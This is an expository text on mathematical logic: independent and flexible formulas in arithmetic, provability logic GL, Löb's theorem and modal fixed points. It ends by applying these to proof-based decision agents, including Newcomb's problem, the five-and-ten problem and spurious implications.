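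Carrying out the proof of the completeness theorem inside M now produces an end-extension N that satisfies the statement and the axioms. Since k is larger than every ordinary number, the first k axioms include all the real axioms of T, so N is a model of T. N's list is s followed by a. To add several numbers at once, one reads each listed number as the code of a finite sequence and joins these sequences together.

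Hamkins also shows that for any infinite sequence of natural numbers, computable or not, there is a model in which the program's list begins with that sequence. The list then has non-standard length, though the sentence "the list is finite" is still true in the model.

The description "the last number on the list" can therefore pick out any number, given a suitable end-extension. Hamkins (2022) combines it with similar descriptions of higher complexity to prove that every countable model of PA has an end-extension in which each element has a definition that nothing else satisfies. *The Universal Finite Set* (Hamkins and Woodin, 2017) gives an analogue in set theory. ZFC proves that the paper's formula defines a finite set, and in any countable model of ZFC, that set can be enlarged to any larger finite set by moving to a suitable larger model.

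### What actually happens cannot stay open

In reality e never halts, the formulas ξ and γ are true of nothing, and Woodin's program lists nothing. This must be so, because T proves the output of any program that halts and so leaves nothing about that output undecided.

The same limit applies to flexible formulas. Suppose γ is a Σ1 formula and γ(n) is true for some number n. Then T proves γ(n) and so refutes the claim that γ holds of nothing. But "x ≠ x" is a Σ1 formula that holds of nothing, so γ is not flexible for Σ1 formulas. Gruza, Kołodziejczyk and Łełyk give a version of this argument inside a weak theory of arithmetic in *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2026). If that theory proves that Con(T) implies that a Σ1 formula is flexible, it also proves that Con(T) implies that the formula holds of nothing.

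Woodin's program resembles e in this respect too. According to Hamkins, Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat showed that the program lists something in exactly those models of T in which Con(T) is false.

A description that is not a program can avoid the limit. Let m be the output of e if e halts, and 17 otherwise. T proves that exactly one number fits this description, and that number is in fact 17, because e never halts. Yet T + "m = a" is consistent for every a, because T + "e outputs a" is. A program can print 17, but T does not prove that this program prints m. A program that followed the description would wait forever for e to halt. An agent that uses the construction needs some way around this difficulty, because it has to act.

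### Consistency statements and Rosser sentences

T proves that "e never halts" is equivalent to Con(T), so Con(T) is one of the sentences this construction leaves undecided, unless T proves its own inconsistency. Visser (2025), in *On a Question of Hamkins'*, asks how flexible Con(T) is, using Kripke's notion of flexibility for single sentences. A sentence χ is flexible for a class Γ over T if T + (χ ↔ π) is consistent for every sentence π in Γ. Being undecided is the special case where Γ contains just one provable and one refutable sentence.

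Visser proves that Con(T) is flexible for Π1 sentences whenever T does not prove ¬Con(T). Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. So PA is consistent with the claim that Con(PA) holds if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though the two statements need not be related.

For the proof, suppose T + (Con(T) ↔ π) is inconsistent for some Π1 sentence π. Let σ be the Σ1 sentence equivalent to ¬π. Then T proves Con(T) ↔ σ, so T + σ proves Con(T). Because σ is Σ1, T + σ also proves that T proves σ, and hence that adding σ to T cannot introduce a contradiction. T + σ therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. Hence T proves ¬σ and, by the equivalence, ¬Con(T).

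The condition excludes theories such as PA + ¬Con(PA), which refute their own consistency statements. For such a theory T, Rosser's construction still gives an undecided sentence R, which T proves equivalent to "for every T-proof of R, there is a T-proof of ¬R that is no larger".

But R is not always flexible for Π1 sentences. Suppose T proves its own inconsistency. Then T proves that R and ¬R both have proofs, and so it proves that a search for the first proof of either one succeeds. T therefore proves that R is equivalent to the claim that this search finds a proof of ¬R first. (A single proof cannot have both sentences as its last line, so there are no ties.) That claim is Σ1, so its negation is a Π1 sentence π, and T refutes R ↔ π.

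Visser's argument also shows that these are the only exceptions, because R is flexible for Π1 sentences whenever T does not prove its own inconsistency. Kripke's construction works for every consistent T. The sentence γ(0) is flexible for Σ1 sentences, so ¬γ(0) is flexible for Π1 sentences.

There is another respect in which undecided sentences can be better or worse behaved. Gödel's construction gives equivalent undecided sentences for equivalent axioms, but it needs more than consistency. Rosser's needs only consistency, but its result may depend on how one words the axiom. Hamkins asked whether one could have both advantages. He wanted a Π1 formula ρ with two properties:

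- If PA + φ is consistent, it leaves ρ(⌜φ⌝) undecided.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, it also proves that ρ(⌜φ⌝) and ρ(⌜ψ⌝) are equivalent.

Kurahashi and Visser's *Extensional Independence* (2025), which supersedes Visser's paper, shows that no formula of any complexity has both properties. Suppose ρ had both. The diagonal lemma gives sentences A and B for which PA proves A ↔ ρ(⌜A⌝) and B ↔ ¬ρ(⌜B⌝). PA + A proves ρ(⌜A⌝) and so decides it, which by the first property means that PA + A is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes A, and it refutes B by the same argument.

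A and B are now both provably equivalent to ⊥. By the second property, PA proves that ρ(⌜A⌝) and ρ(⌜B⌝) are equivalent to ρ(⌜⊥⌝), and so to each other. But PA refutes ρ(⌜A⌝) because it refutes A, and it proves ρ(⌜B⌝) because it refutes B, so PA would be inconsistent.

The contradiction comes entirely from sentences that PA refutes. Kurahashi and Visser show that if one requires the second property only for sentences consistent with PA, some Π1 formula meets both requirements. They obtain it from a version of Rosser's construction.

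### Storing arithmetical truth in a formula

An independent formula can follow any pattern on the ordinary numbers, so it can encode a set that no formula of arithmetic defines in the standard model. Gruza and colleagues use this to answer a question Enayat asked about PA.

The question concerns a property called solidity. Suppose a model M of a theory defines another model N of the theory, N in turn defines a copy of M, and M can define an isomorphism between itself and that copy. The theory is solid if, whenever this happens, M can also define an isomorphism between itself and N. PA is solid, but many of its natural fragments are not. Enayat asked whether any theory weaker than PA is solid. Trivial examples exist, so the interesting cases are theories that still contain a reasonable amount of arithmetic. If none of these were solid, solidity would give a very general characterisation of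 PA.

Gruza and colleagues show that such theories exist. For any n, they start with PA restricted to induction for Σ(n+1) formulas and take a Σ1 formula ξ that is flexible over this theory. Because ξ is flexible, the theory has a model in which the ordinary numbers satisfying ξ are exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. They keep only the elements of this model that some Σ(n+1) formula defines.

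The remaining model must be non-standard, because ξ holds of something in it but of nothing in the standard model. It satisfies induction for Σn formulas but not all of PA, so a formula can single out the ordinary numbers in it, which is impossible in a non-standard model of PA. On those numbers, ξ defines truth for the standard model. By Tarski's theorem, no formula can define that truth within the standard model itself.

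Under the new theory, in effect, either PA holds or the universe is a model of this special kind. Gruza and colleagues prove that the theory is solid. It contains induction for Σn formulas and is strictly weaker than PA. Since n can be arbitrarily large, there are solid theories weaker than PA with any given finite level of induction.

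## Which self-referential definitions does provability logic allow?

Gödel's sentence G and the program e both refer to themselves, and establishing what T can prove about them took a separate argument for each. When an object refers to itself only through "T proves", a single method shows what its definition is equivalent to. The method comes from provability logic, which keeps only □ and the logical connectives from the language of arithmetic.

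### The axioms of GL

The formulas of provability logic consist of variables p, q and so on, the contradiction ⊥, the connectives and □. We write ⊤ for ¬⊥. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Martin Löb. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies and all formulas of these two forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's axiom.

GL has two rules. The first lets us infer B from A and A → B. The second lets us infer □A from A, but only when A is a theorem. It therefore does not yield A → □A, which would mean that every truth has a proof.

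In an arithmetical reading of a formula, each variable stands for a sentence of arithmetic and □ stands for provability in T. Under every such reading, each theorem of GL becomes a theorem of T. The rule for □ and the first form of axiom are two of the three conditions behind the second incompleteness theorem. The third, □A → □□A, follows from Löb's axiom. Let C be A ∧ □A. If A holds, then so does □C → C, because □C implies □A. By the rule for □ and the first form of axiom, □A therefore implies □(□C → C). Löb's axiom then gives □C, which implies □□A.

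Logics of knowledge usually include □A → A, since nobody can know something false, but GL cannot include it. If □⊥ → ⊥ were a theorem, the necessitation rule would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, and that paper did not cover arithmetic.

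### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and H is equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove H? At first sight either answer seems possible, because H is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not. Löb settled the question with a general theorem:

If T proves □q → q, then T proves q.

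PA proves □H → H, so it proves H.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, illustrate with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. (A similar sentence proves that he does not.)

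Arithmetic escapes the paradox because, by Tarski's theorem, it has no formula for "true". It does have a formula for "provable", and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence p for which T proves

p ↔ (□p → q).

Now suppose that T proves □q → q.

1. By the equivalence, T proves p → (□p → q).
2. By the first two conditions on □, T proves □p → (□□p → □q).
3. T also proves □p → □□p, so it proves □p → □q.
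4. Together with the assumption □q → q, this gives □p → q.
5. But □p → q is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves p.
6. T therefore proves □p and, by step 4, q.

Only step 4 uses the assumption, which allows the move from "provable" to "true" that Curry's argument takes for granted. The whole argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □(□q → q) → □q, which is why Löb's axiom is correct for T. The second incompleteness theorem is the case q = ⊥. Since ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, if T proves ¬□⊥, then T proves ⊥.

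### Solovay's theorem

GL's theorems hold for PA, and Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that PA obeys no laws of provability beyond those GL can derive. So GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from choosing sentences for the formula's variables.

The harder half is to show that, for each formula GL does not prove, some choice of sentences turns it into a statement PA does not prove. Solovay started from a result Krister Segerberg published in 1971 about finite trees in which each variable is assigned true or false at each node. Connectives work as usual, and □A is true at a node if A is true at every node above it. Segerberg showed that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at the root of every such tree. So if GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some tree, and Solovay found arithmetical sentences that imitate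 this tree inside PA.

For example, □p ∨ □¬p is false at the root of a tree with two branches if p is true at the end of one and false at the end of the other. So there is an arithmetical sentence φ for which PA does not prove □φ ∨ □¬φ. PA proves neither φ nor ¬φ, since if it proved φ it would also prove □φ, and if it proved ¬φ it would also prove □¬φ. This is another proof of the first incompleteness theorem for PA.

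Dick de Jongh and others extended Solovay's theorem to every Σ1-sound T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, much less than PA. Σ1-soundness matters because PA + ¬Con(PA), which lacks it, proves its own inconsistency. So □⊥ is a theorem for this theory, although GL does not prove □⊥. GL's theorems still hold for such a theory, but it also has other laws of provability.

An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, but no algorithm can do this for PA. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that GL is the same for many different theories, so it cannot express the differences between them.

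### Definitions that refer to themselves through □

A formula A(p) is modalised in p if every occurrence of p is inside a □. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalised in p, but p ∧ □p is not, because its first p is outside the box. In the mid-1970s de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem: if A(p) is modalised in p, there is a formula B without p, using only the other variables of A(p), for which GL proves

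B ↔ A(B).

B is a fixed point of A(p). The diagonal lemma provides an arithmetical sentence that satisfies such an equivalence, but that sentence refers to its own code. The fixed-point theorem gives a solution without self-reference.

The solution is also unique, in the sense that any two fixed points of A(p) are provably equivalent. De Jongh, Sambin and Claudio Bernardi each found this, and the proof is short. Suppose T proves both p ↔ A(p) and r ↔ A(r). If p and r are provably equivalent, one can replace the other inside a □ without changing the truth of the formula. Since A(p) has p only inside boxes, T proves

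□(p ↔ r) → (A(p) ↔ A(r)),

and hence □(p ↔ r) → (p ↔ r). By Löb's theorem, T proves p ↔ r. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, adapt the same argument to a constructive logic.

T proves G ↔ ¬□G for many sentences G, but it also proves that all of them are equivalent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) relies on this uniqueness for agents defined by fixed points, so the agents' actions towards each other depend on their modal formulas and not on other details of their code.

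When p occurs inside only one box, A(p) can be written as B(□D(p)), where p does not occur elsewhere in B. Replacing □D(p) with ⊤ gives B(⊤), and substituting B(⊤) for p in A(p) gives the fixed point B(□D(B(⊤))).

To see why, suppose T proves p ↔ B(□D(p)). We need to show that □D(p) and □D(B(⊤)) are equivalent.

- Suppose □D(p). Then □□D(p), so T proves that the box in the definition is true and therefore that p is equivalent to B(⊤). Hence □D(B(⊤)).
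- Suppose □D(B(⊤)). Inside T, if □D(p) holds, then p is equivalent to B(⊤), and provably so, which makes D(p) equivalent to D(B(⊤)). T therefore proves □D(p) → D(p), and Löb's axiom gives □D(p).

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence p that satisfies p ↔ (□p → q). Replacing □p by ⊤ gives ⊤ → q, which is just q, so the fixed point is □q → q. This means p is equivalent to the assumption of the theorem. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* extends the recipe to formulas with several boxes, by removing one box at a time, and to several definitions that refer to each other.

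If we replace Löb's axiom with the weaker □A → □□A, modalised formulas need not have fixed points. For a constructive version of this weaker logic, *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) shows that adding fixed points for all modalised formulas is equivalent to adding Löb's axiom. The proof of Löb's theorem already suggests this result, since it used only one fixed point and the three conditions.

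If p occurs outside a box, its definition can have no solution or more than one. No sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p in a consistent theory, and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) cites a theorem of Visser's that a fixed point exists whenever every occurrence of p outside a box is positive, meaning that it lies under an even number of negations. This covers p ↔ p but not p ↔ ¬p.

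When quantifiers are added to GL, a modalised formula may have no fixed point. Franco Montagna found an example, as *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) recounts. The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence of arithmetic that satisfies the defining equivalence, but no formula of the modal language expresses that sentence without self-reference.

### Evaluation by ranks

Segerberg's trees give a quicker way to find fixed points when p is the only variable. Let the rank of a node be the number of steps in the longest path upwards from it, so that a node with nothing above it has rank 0. Without other variables, nodes of the same rank always agree, so we can forget the tree and work through the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on. There is only one rule for □:

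□A is true at rank n if A is true at every rank below n.

No rank is below 0, so every □A is true at rank 0, including □⊥. But □⊥ is false at every higher rank, because ⊥ is false at rank 0.

Under this rule, Löb's axiom is the principle of induction. The formula □(□A → A) is true at rank n if, for each m below n, A is true at m whenever it is true at all ranks below m. If that holds, A is true at 0, then at 1, and so on up to n − 1, so □A is true at n.

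The rule also explains why p must be inside a box. In a modalised definition, p's value at rank n depends only on its values at lower ranks, so we can work upwards one rank at a time, and each value is uniquely determined. The definition p ↔ ¬p would instead require p to have the opposite of its own value at the same rank. A definition can therefore make an object depend on what T proves about it, but not on the opposite of what is true of it. Gross and colleagues describe a similar difference between two programs. Their program for Curry's sentence runs forever because it has to evaluate the sentence before it can evaluate the sentence, while the version with "provable" only has to refer to the sentence's code.

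The calculation doesn't need to go on forever either. A box that becomes false at some rank stays false at all higher ranks. If no box changes between one rank and the next, every formula has the same value at both, so nothing changes after that. The values in a definition with n boxes can therefore change at most n times, and they are all constant from rank n onwards.

We can read the solution off the finished table. The formula □^n⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true at the ranks below n and false at all others, so □^(n+1)⊥ ∧ ¬□^n⊥ is true at rank n only. We can express any pattern that eventually becomes constant by joining such formulas with "or" and negating the result if necessary.

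Rank 0 corresponds to the models of arithmetic in which □⊥, the sentence stating that T is inconsistent, is true. At rank 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. PA + ¬Con(PA) is such a theory. If T is Σ1-sound, however, □^n⊥ is false for every n. For example, if □□⊥ were true, T would prove the Σ1 sentence □⊥, so □⊥ would be true and T would be inconsistent.

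So for a Σ1-sound T, the actual truth value of a formula without variables is the one it has at all sufficiently high ranks. □A is true at all sufficiently high ranks exactly when A is true at every rank, so T proves A exactly when A is true at every rank. T refutes A exactly when A is false at every rank. If A is true at some ranks and false at others, T leaves A undecided.

### Gödel's and Henkin's sentences

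Gödel's sentence p satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. At rank 0, □p is true, so p is false. This makes □p false at every higher rank, so p is true there.

| Rank | □p | p, which equals ¬□p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

The definition of Gödel's sentence has one box, so the sentence's truth value does not change after rank 1. It is false at rank 0 and true at every later rank, as ¬□⊥ is, so it is equivalent to Con(T). Its value at high ranks is its actual value, which is true. Because its column contains both truth values, a Σ1-sound T neither proves nor refutes it.

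Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p.

| Rank | □p | p, which equals □p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | true |

The sentence that asserts its own provability is true at every rank, so the fixed point is ⊤ and T proves the sentence, as Löb found. Every box is true at rank 0, which breaks the symmetry between "provable and true" and "unprovable and false".

Two sentences that refer to each other need a column each. Take p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p:

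| Rank | □q | □p | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

The sentence p is true only at rank 0, so it is equivalent to □⊥. The sentence q is false at ranks 0 and 1 and true at every higher rank, so it is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which means T does not prove its own inconsistency.

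### Acting if one provably does not act

The last example is p ↔ □¬p. Here p means "the program acts", and the program's code makes it act if and only if T proves that it does not.

| Rank | □¬p | p, which equals □¬p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false |

At rank 0 the box is true, so p is true. From rank 1 onwards there is a lower rank at which ¬p is false, so the box is false and p is false too. The fixed point is □⊥: the program acts exactly if T is inconsistent. The recipe gives the same answer, since replacing □¬p by ⊤ gives ⊤, and putting ⊤ in the place of p gives □¬⊤, or □⊥. (This is the negation of Gödel's sentence. If G ↔ ¬□G, then ¬G is true exactly if T proves G, the negation of ¬G.)

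If T is consistent, p is false and the program does not act. But T does not prove this, since that would amount to proving Con(T). A Σ1-sound T does not prove p either, because p is false. However, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency and so wrongly proves that its program acts.

The definition "I act exactly if I do not act" is p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution. There is exactly one solution if the definition is changed to "I act exactly if it is provable that I do not act". The program this defines is a version of e with a single possible output. It never acts, but T cannot prove that it doesn't.

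## Why does an agent choose badly if it can prove what it will do?

Unlike a program that acts if and only if T proves that it does not act, a proof-based agent has a goal, which is the best outcome it can prove. Its action still depends on what T proves about that action, so Löb's theorem applies to the agent and can make it take the worse of two options.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The idea of choosing by proof grew out of work on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very reliable predictor fills two boxes before an agent chooses to take either both boxes or only box 2. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only box 2, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both.

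The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both even when the boxes are transparent, though it grants that almost everyone who takes one box in that version leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose view the essay opposes, judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, which favours taking one box.

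Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov also wanted an agent that takes one box. They built on Wei Dai's proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. It says a program should choose its output based on what follows logically from each possible output. The choice affects every program that calls it and every program that computes the same output with different code. The physical universe can be treated as another such program, with the agent inside it. Wei Dai left the hard part, working out the consequences, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

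Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, put a search for proofs in its place. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that calls A and returns a payoff. A has the source code of both. Newcomb's problem becomes:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    if A() = 1 then box2 = 1000000, else box2 = 0          (prediction)
    if A() = 1 then return box2, else return box1 + box2   (choice)
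```

Here 1 means taking only box 2, and 2 means taking both boxes. The two calls run the same program, so U returns either 1,000,000 or 1,000. It never returns 1,001,000, the payoff that makes taking both boxes look attractive.

If every world were like this one, A would not need proofs, because it could substitute each possible output for both calls and compare the results. But *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) points out that the predictor might use a different program, A2, which always computes the same output as A but looks nothing like it. If A varies only the call it recognises as its own, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes seems to gain $1,000. If T proves that A2() = A(), however, a proof about A's output is also a proof about the prediction. Nesov therefore wants the agent to work out where its choice makes a difference, without being given a list of those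 places in the problem statement.

### Choosing by implication

Slepnev's agent looks through all T's proofs up to some maximum length. It notes every theorem of the form

A() = a → U() = u

and takes the action a that comes with the highest u. For Newcomb's problem, T proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 from the code of U alone. So A returns 1, provided that it finds nothing better for action 2.

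That proviso matters because an implication (→) is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Once A returns 1, "A() = 2" is false, so A() = 2 → U() = u is true for every u, including a billion.

An agent therefore can't rely on implications merely because they are true. A comment on Slepnev's post gives an example in which U returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose A gets its implications from an adviser, who asserts A() = 1 → U() = 1 and A() = 2 → U() = 5. If A believes the adviser, it takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both assertions true.

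Provability is a stricter requirement than truth. In Newcomb's problem, T proves A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. If T also proves A() = 2 → U() = 5, it proves A() ≠ 2, because U() can't equal both 1,000 and 5. Conversely, if T proves A() ≠ 2, it proves A() = 2 → U() = u for every u. An implication is called spurious if T can prove it only because T refutes its first part, so there are no spurious implications unless T refutes one of A's actions.

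Slepnev's 2010 agent has some protection against spurious implications, because it finishes its search before it acts and then takes the action with the highest u. Suppose T refuted action 2 with a proof well below the maximum length. A slightly longer proof would then give A() = 2 → U() = 10^100, and A would take action 2. T can retrace A's run and prove that A takes action 2, so T would be inconsistent. But this protection requires the longer proof to fit within the length limit, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, objects that the limit is a "magic constant" that nothing in U determines. Without a limit, the agent needs another stopping rule, such as stopping once it has found one implication for each action, and an implication it finds that way may be spurious.

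### The five-and-ten problem

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that this could happen. The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, where the agent cares only about the money. Let A() = 5 and A() = 10 stand for taking each bill, so that U returns whatever A returns. The agent keeps the first implication it finds for each action and compares the two values.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a derivation that ends with A taking the $5. The asterisks mark the two steps that need information about A's search order.

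1. T proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of U.
2. T therefore proves □(A() = 5 → U() = 5).
3. (\*) T proves that A finds this implication and keeps 5 as the value of taking the $5.
4. T proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because A takes only one bill.
5. T proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a refuted first part makes any implication provable.
6. (\*) T proves that if □(A() = 5), then A finds this last implication and keeps 0 as the value of taking the $10.
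7. An agent that compares 5 with 0 takes the $5. So T proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
8. By Löb's theorem, T proves A() = 5.

If T is sound, A really does take the $5.

Steps 3 and 6 go from "there is a proof" to "A finds this proof before any other about the same action". The existence of a proof would not be enough, because a T that refutes A() = 10 also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, and A might find that proof first. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps can't always be available. If they were, swapping the two bills in the argument would prove A() = 10 as well, and T would be inconsistent.

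To make the order explicit, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that answers whether T proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent has a list of possible outcomes. It asks about them in turn and keeps the first outcome for which T proves the implication. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. T proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, so it can prove A() = 10 → U() = 0 only if it refutes A() = 10, which amounts to proving A() = 5. The agent therefore takes the $5 exactly if T proves that it takes the $5:

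A() = 5 ↔ □(A() = 5).

This is Henkin's sentence, the one equivalent to its own provability, and T proves it.

Benson-Tilsen shows that the choice depends only on the real outcomes, the outcome at the head of each list, and the rule for breaking ties. For the two bills, this gives results such as the following:

| Tried first for the $5 | Tried first for the $10 | In a tie, A takes | A actually takes |
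|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (no tie possible) | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | (no tie possible) | $10 |

When both lists begin with 0, the tie-break rule decides whether the agent gets $5 or $10, although no tie ever occurs. A tie would require T to refute both actions, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. But T cannot prove its own consistency, so proofs in T about A must also cover that case.

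In every row, T proves which bill A takes. This is harmless when A takes the $10, because the spurious implications are then about the $5 and at worst make it look even less valuable. A chooses badly when T proves that A does not take the better action and a spurious low value for that action comes ahead of the real one.

### Why nothing in the proof is wrong

When the agent takes the $5, T proves A() = 5, U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 0. All three are true, the last because A never takes the $10. The mistake is in the choice rule, which uses that implication to determine what A would get if it took the $10. The implication is true regardless of what U would pay for that action.

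Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency* that the agent cannot get rid of the error by thinking longer. Their version of the agent takes the $10 by default, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 leads to more. If T proves that taking the $5 implies a payoff of 5 and taking the $10 implies a payoff of 0, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes both implications true. By Löb's theorem, T does prove them, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

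*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent isn't trying to maximise anything, because its programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary statement and act on that. The objection has some force, and Demski and Garrabrant admit to having "slightly cheated", since only the default action breaks the symmetry between the bills. An agent that accepted any proof comparing the two actions, and looked at short proofs first, would take the $10, because the proper implications follow from U's code in a line or two. The five-and-ten problem therefore shows that an agent can follow its choice rule exactly, use only valid proofs and still choose the worse option, but it does not show that every proof-based agent fails.

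### A proof that makes itself true

An agent might rely on a separate program to search for proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that such an agent can choose badly even if it checks every proof it receives.

U now pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent takes a proof as input. If the proof is valid and establishes, for some a and u, that

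A() = a → U() = u, and A() ≠ a → U() ≤ u,

then A returns a. Otherwise it solves the problem by its own means. The test seems reasonable, since it asks for a proof that no other action does better than a.

A proof that discusses A's response to that very proof would have to contain itself, and no proof is long enough for that. Slepnev therefore introduces a short program Q that produces the proof, so that the proof only needs to mention Q's code. Let X be the sentence

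A() = 1 → U() = 5, and A() ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5,

where A() now means the output of A when Q supplies its input. Q goes through all T's proofs until it finds one of X, and hands it over.

The first half of X is true whatever A does, but the second half is false if A takes any action other than 1, since U then returns 10. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, A checks it and returns 1, and the second half of X is true because A() ≠ 1 is false. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a valid proof, and A takes action 1 and gets 5.

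Nesov argues in a comment on the post that Q is dangerous because it is selective about which proof it accepts. An ordinary search accepts the first suitable proof, but Q skips every natural proof that action 2 is better and continues until it finds the one it is built to find. Because A acts on the result, this selectiveness is enough to make the statement Q favors provable. A search of this kind can lead the agent to a bad action using only valid proofs.

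Slepnev adds that the same thing might happen without any malice. Suppose U does a long, complicated computation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to work through that computation. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it, and so stays about as short as before. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. (If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0, the agent might take the right action for the wrong reason.)

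### Would shorter proofs be better evidence?

Preferring short proofs is an obvious way to try to separate spurious implications from proper ones, and it works for the two bills. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* says that in a simple world the agent will probably find the correct proof first, but predicts that the risk of finding a spurious one will grow as the world becomes more complicated. Slepnev's long computation is a reason to expect this.

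A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a more careful test, in which P → Q counts as "silly" if its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q. Slepnev replied that such a test can be defeated by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Changing the lengths of proofs can change the agent's choice, even if the same theorems remain provable. Suppose A searches a version of PA, shortest proofs first, that has two extra axioms, A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 0. Each axiom has a one-line proof, so A finds these implications first and takes the $5, which makes both axioms true. This can be proved in PA by retracing A's short run, so both axioms were already theorems of PA, and the new system proves exactly what PA proves. Slepnev concluded that any proof that an agent behaves well under such a test would have to rely on fine details of the search order,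 which nobody knew how to discuss formally.

Changing only the world program, and not the formal system, is harder. A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post, orthonormal, asked whether one could write U so that an agent that searches by length finds a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know. Another commenter, gRR, tried several worlds that search for proofs themselves and return a utility that depends on what they find. Slepnev objected to an early attempt because Löb's theorem needs "if this statement is provable, it is true", which doesn't follow if A might find a different proof first.

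*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* later responded to Garrabrant's conjecture connecting proof length with what would really happen. It described a world in which the misleading implication does have the shorter proof. In this world, action 2 gives a utility of 5, while action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a PA-proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10 of length at most n.

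PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But reason in PA, and suppose that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. Then:

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. A took action 1, so it found a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10.
3. PA also proves A() = 1, by retracing A's run, and so it proves U() = 10.
4. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which by the second incompleteness theorem means that it is inconsistent. This contradicts step 1.

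So PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0 with a short proof, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10 must be longer than n, because A would find a shorter one and act on it, and the same argument would then make PA inconsistent. An agent that trusted the shorter proof would conclude that action 1 yields zero utility. The post attributes the problem to step 2, which works backwards from the action to the search that caused it. This inference is logically valid, but it is not how one determines what an action would cause.

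Other early proposals did not depend on proof length. One was to trust an implication if its proof uses only the code of U and nothing about A, as the proofs in Newcomb's problem do. Slepnev objected that A does not receive U's code already divided into A and everything else. A has to find the copies of itself in U, which may require facts about its own code.

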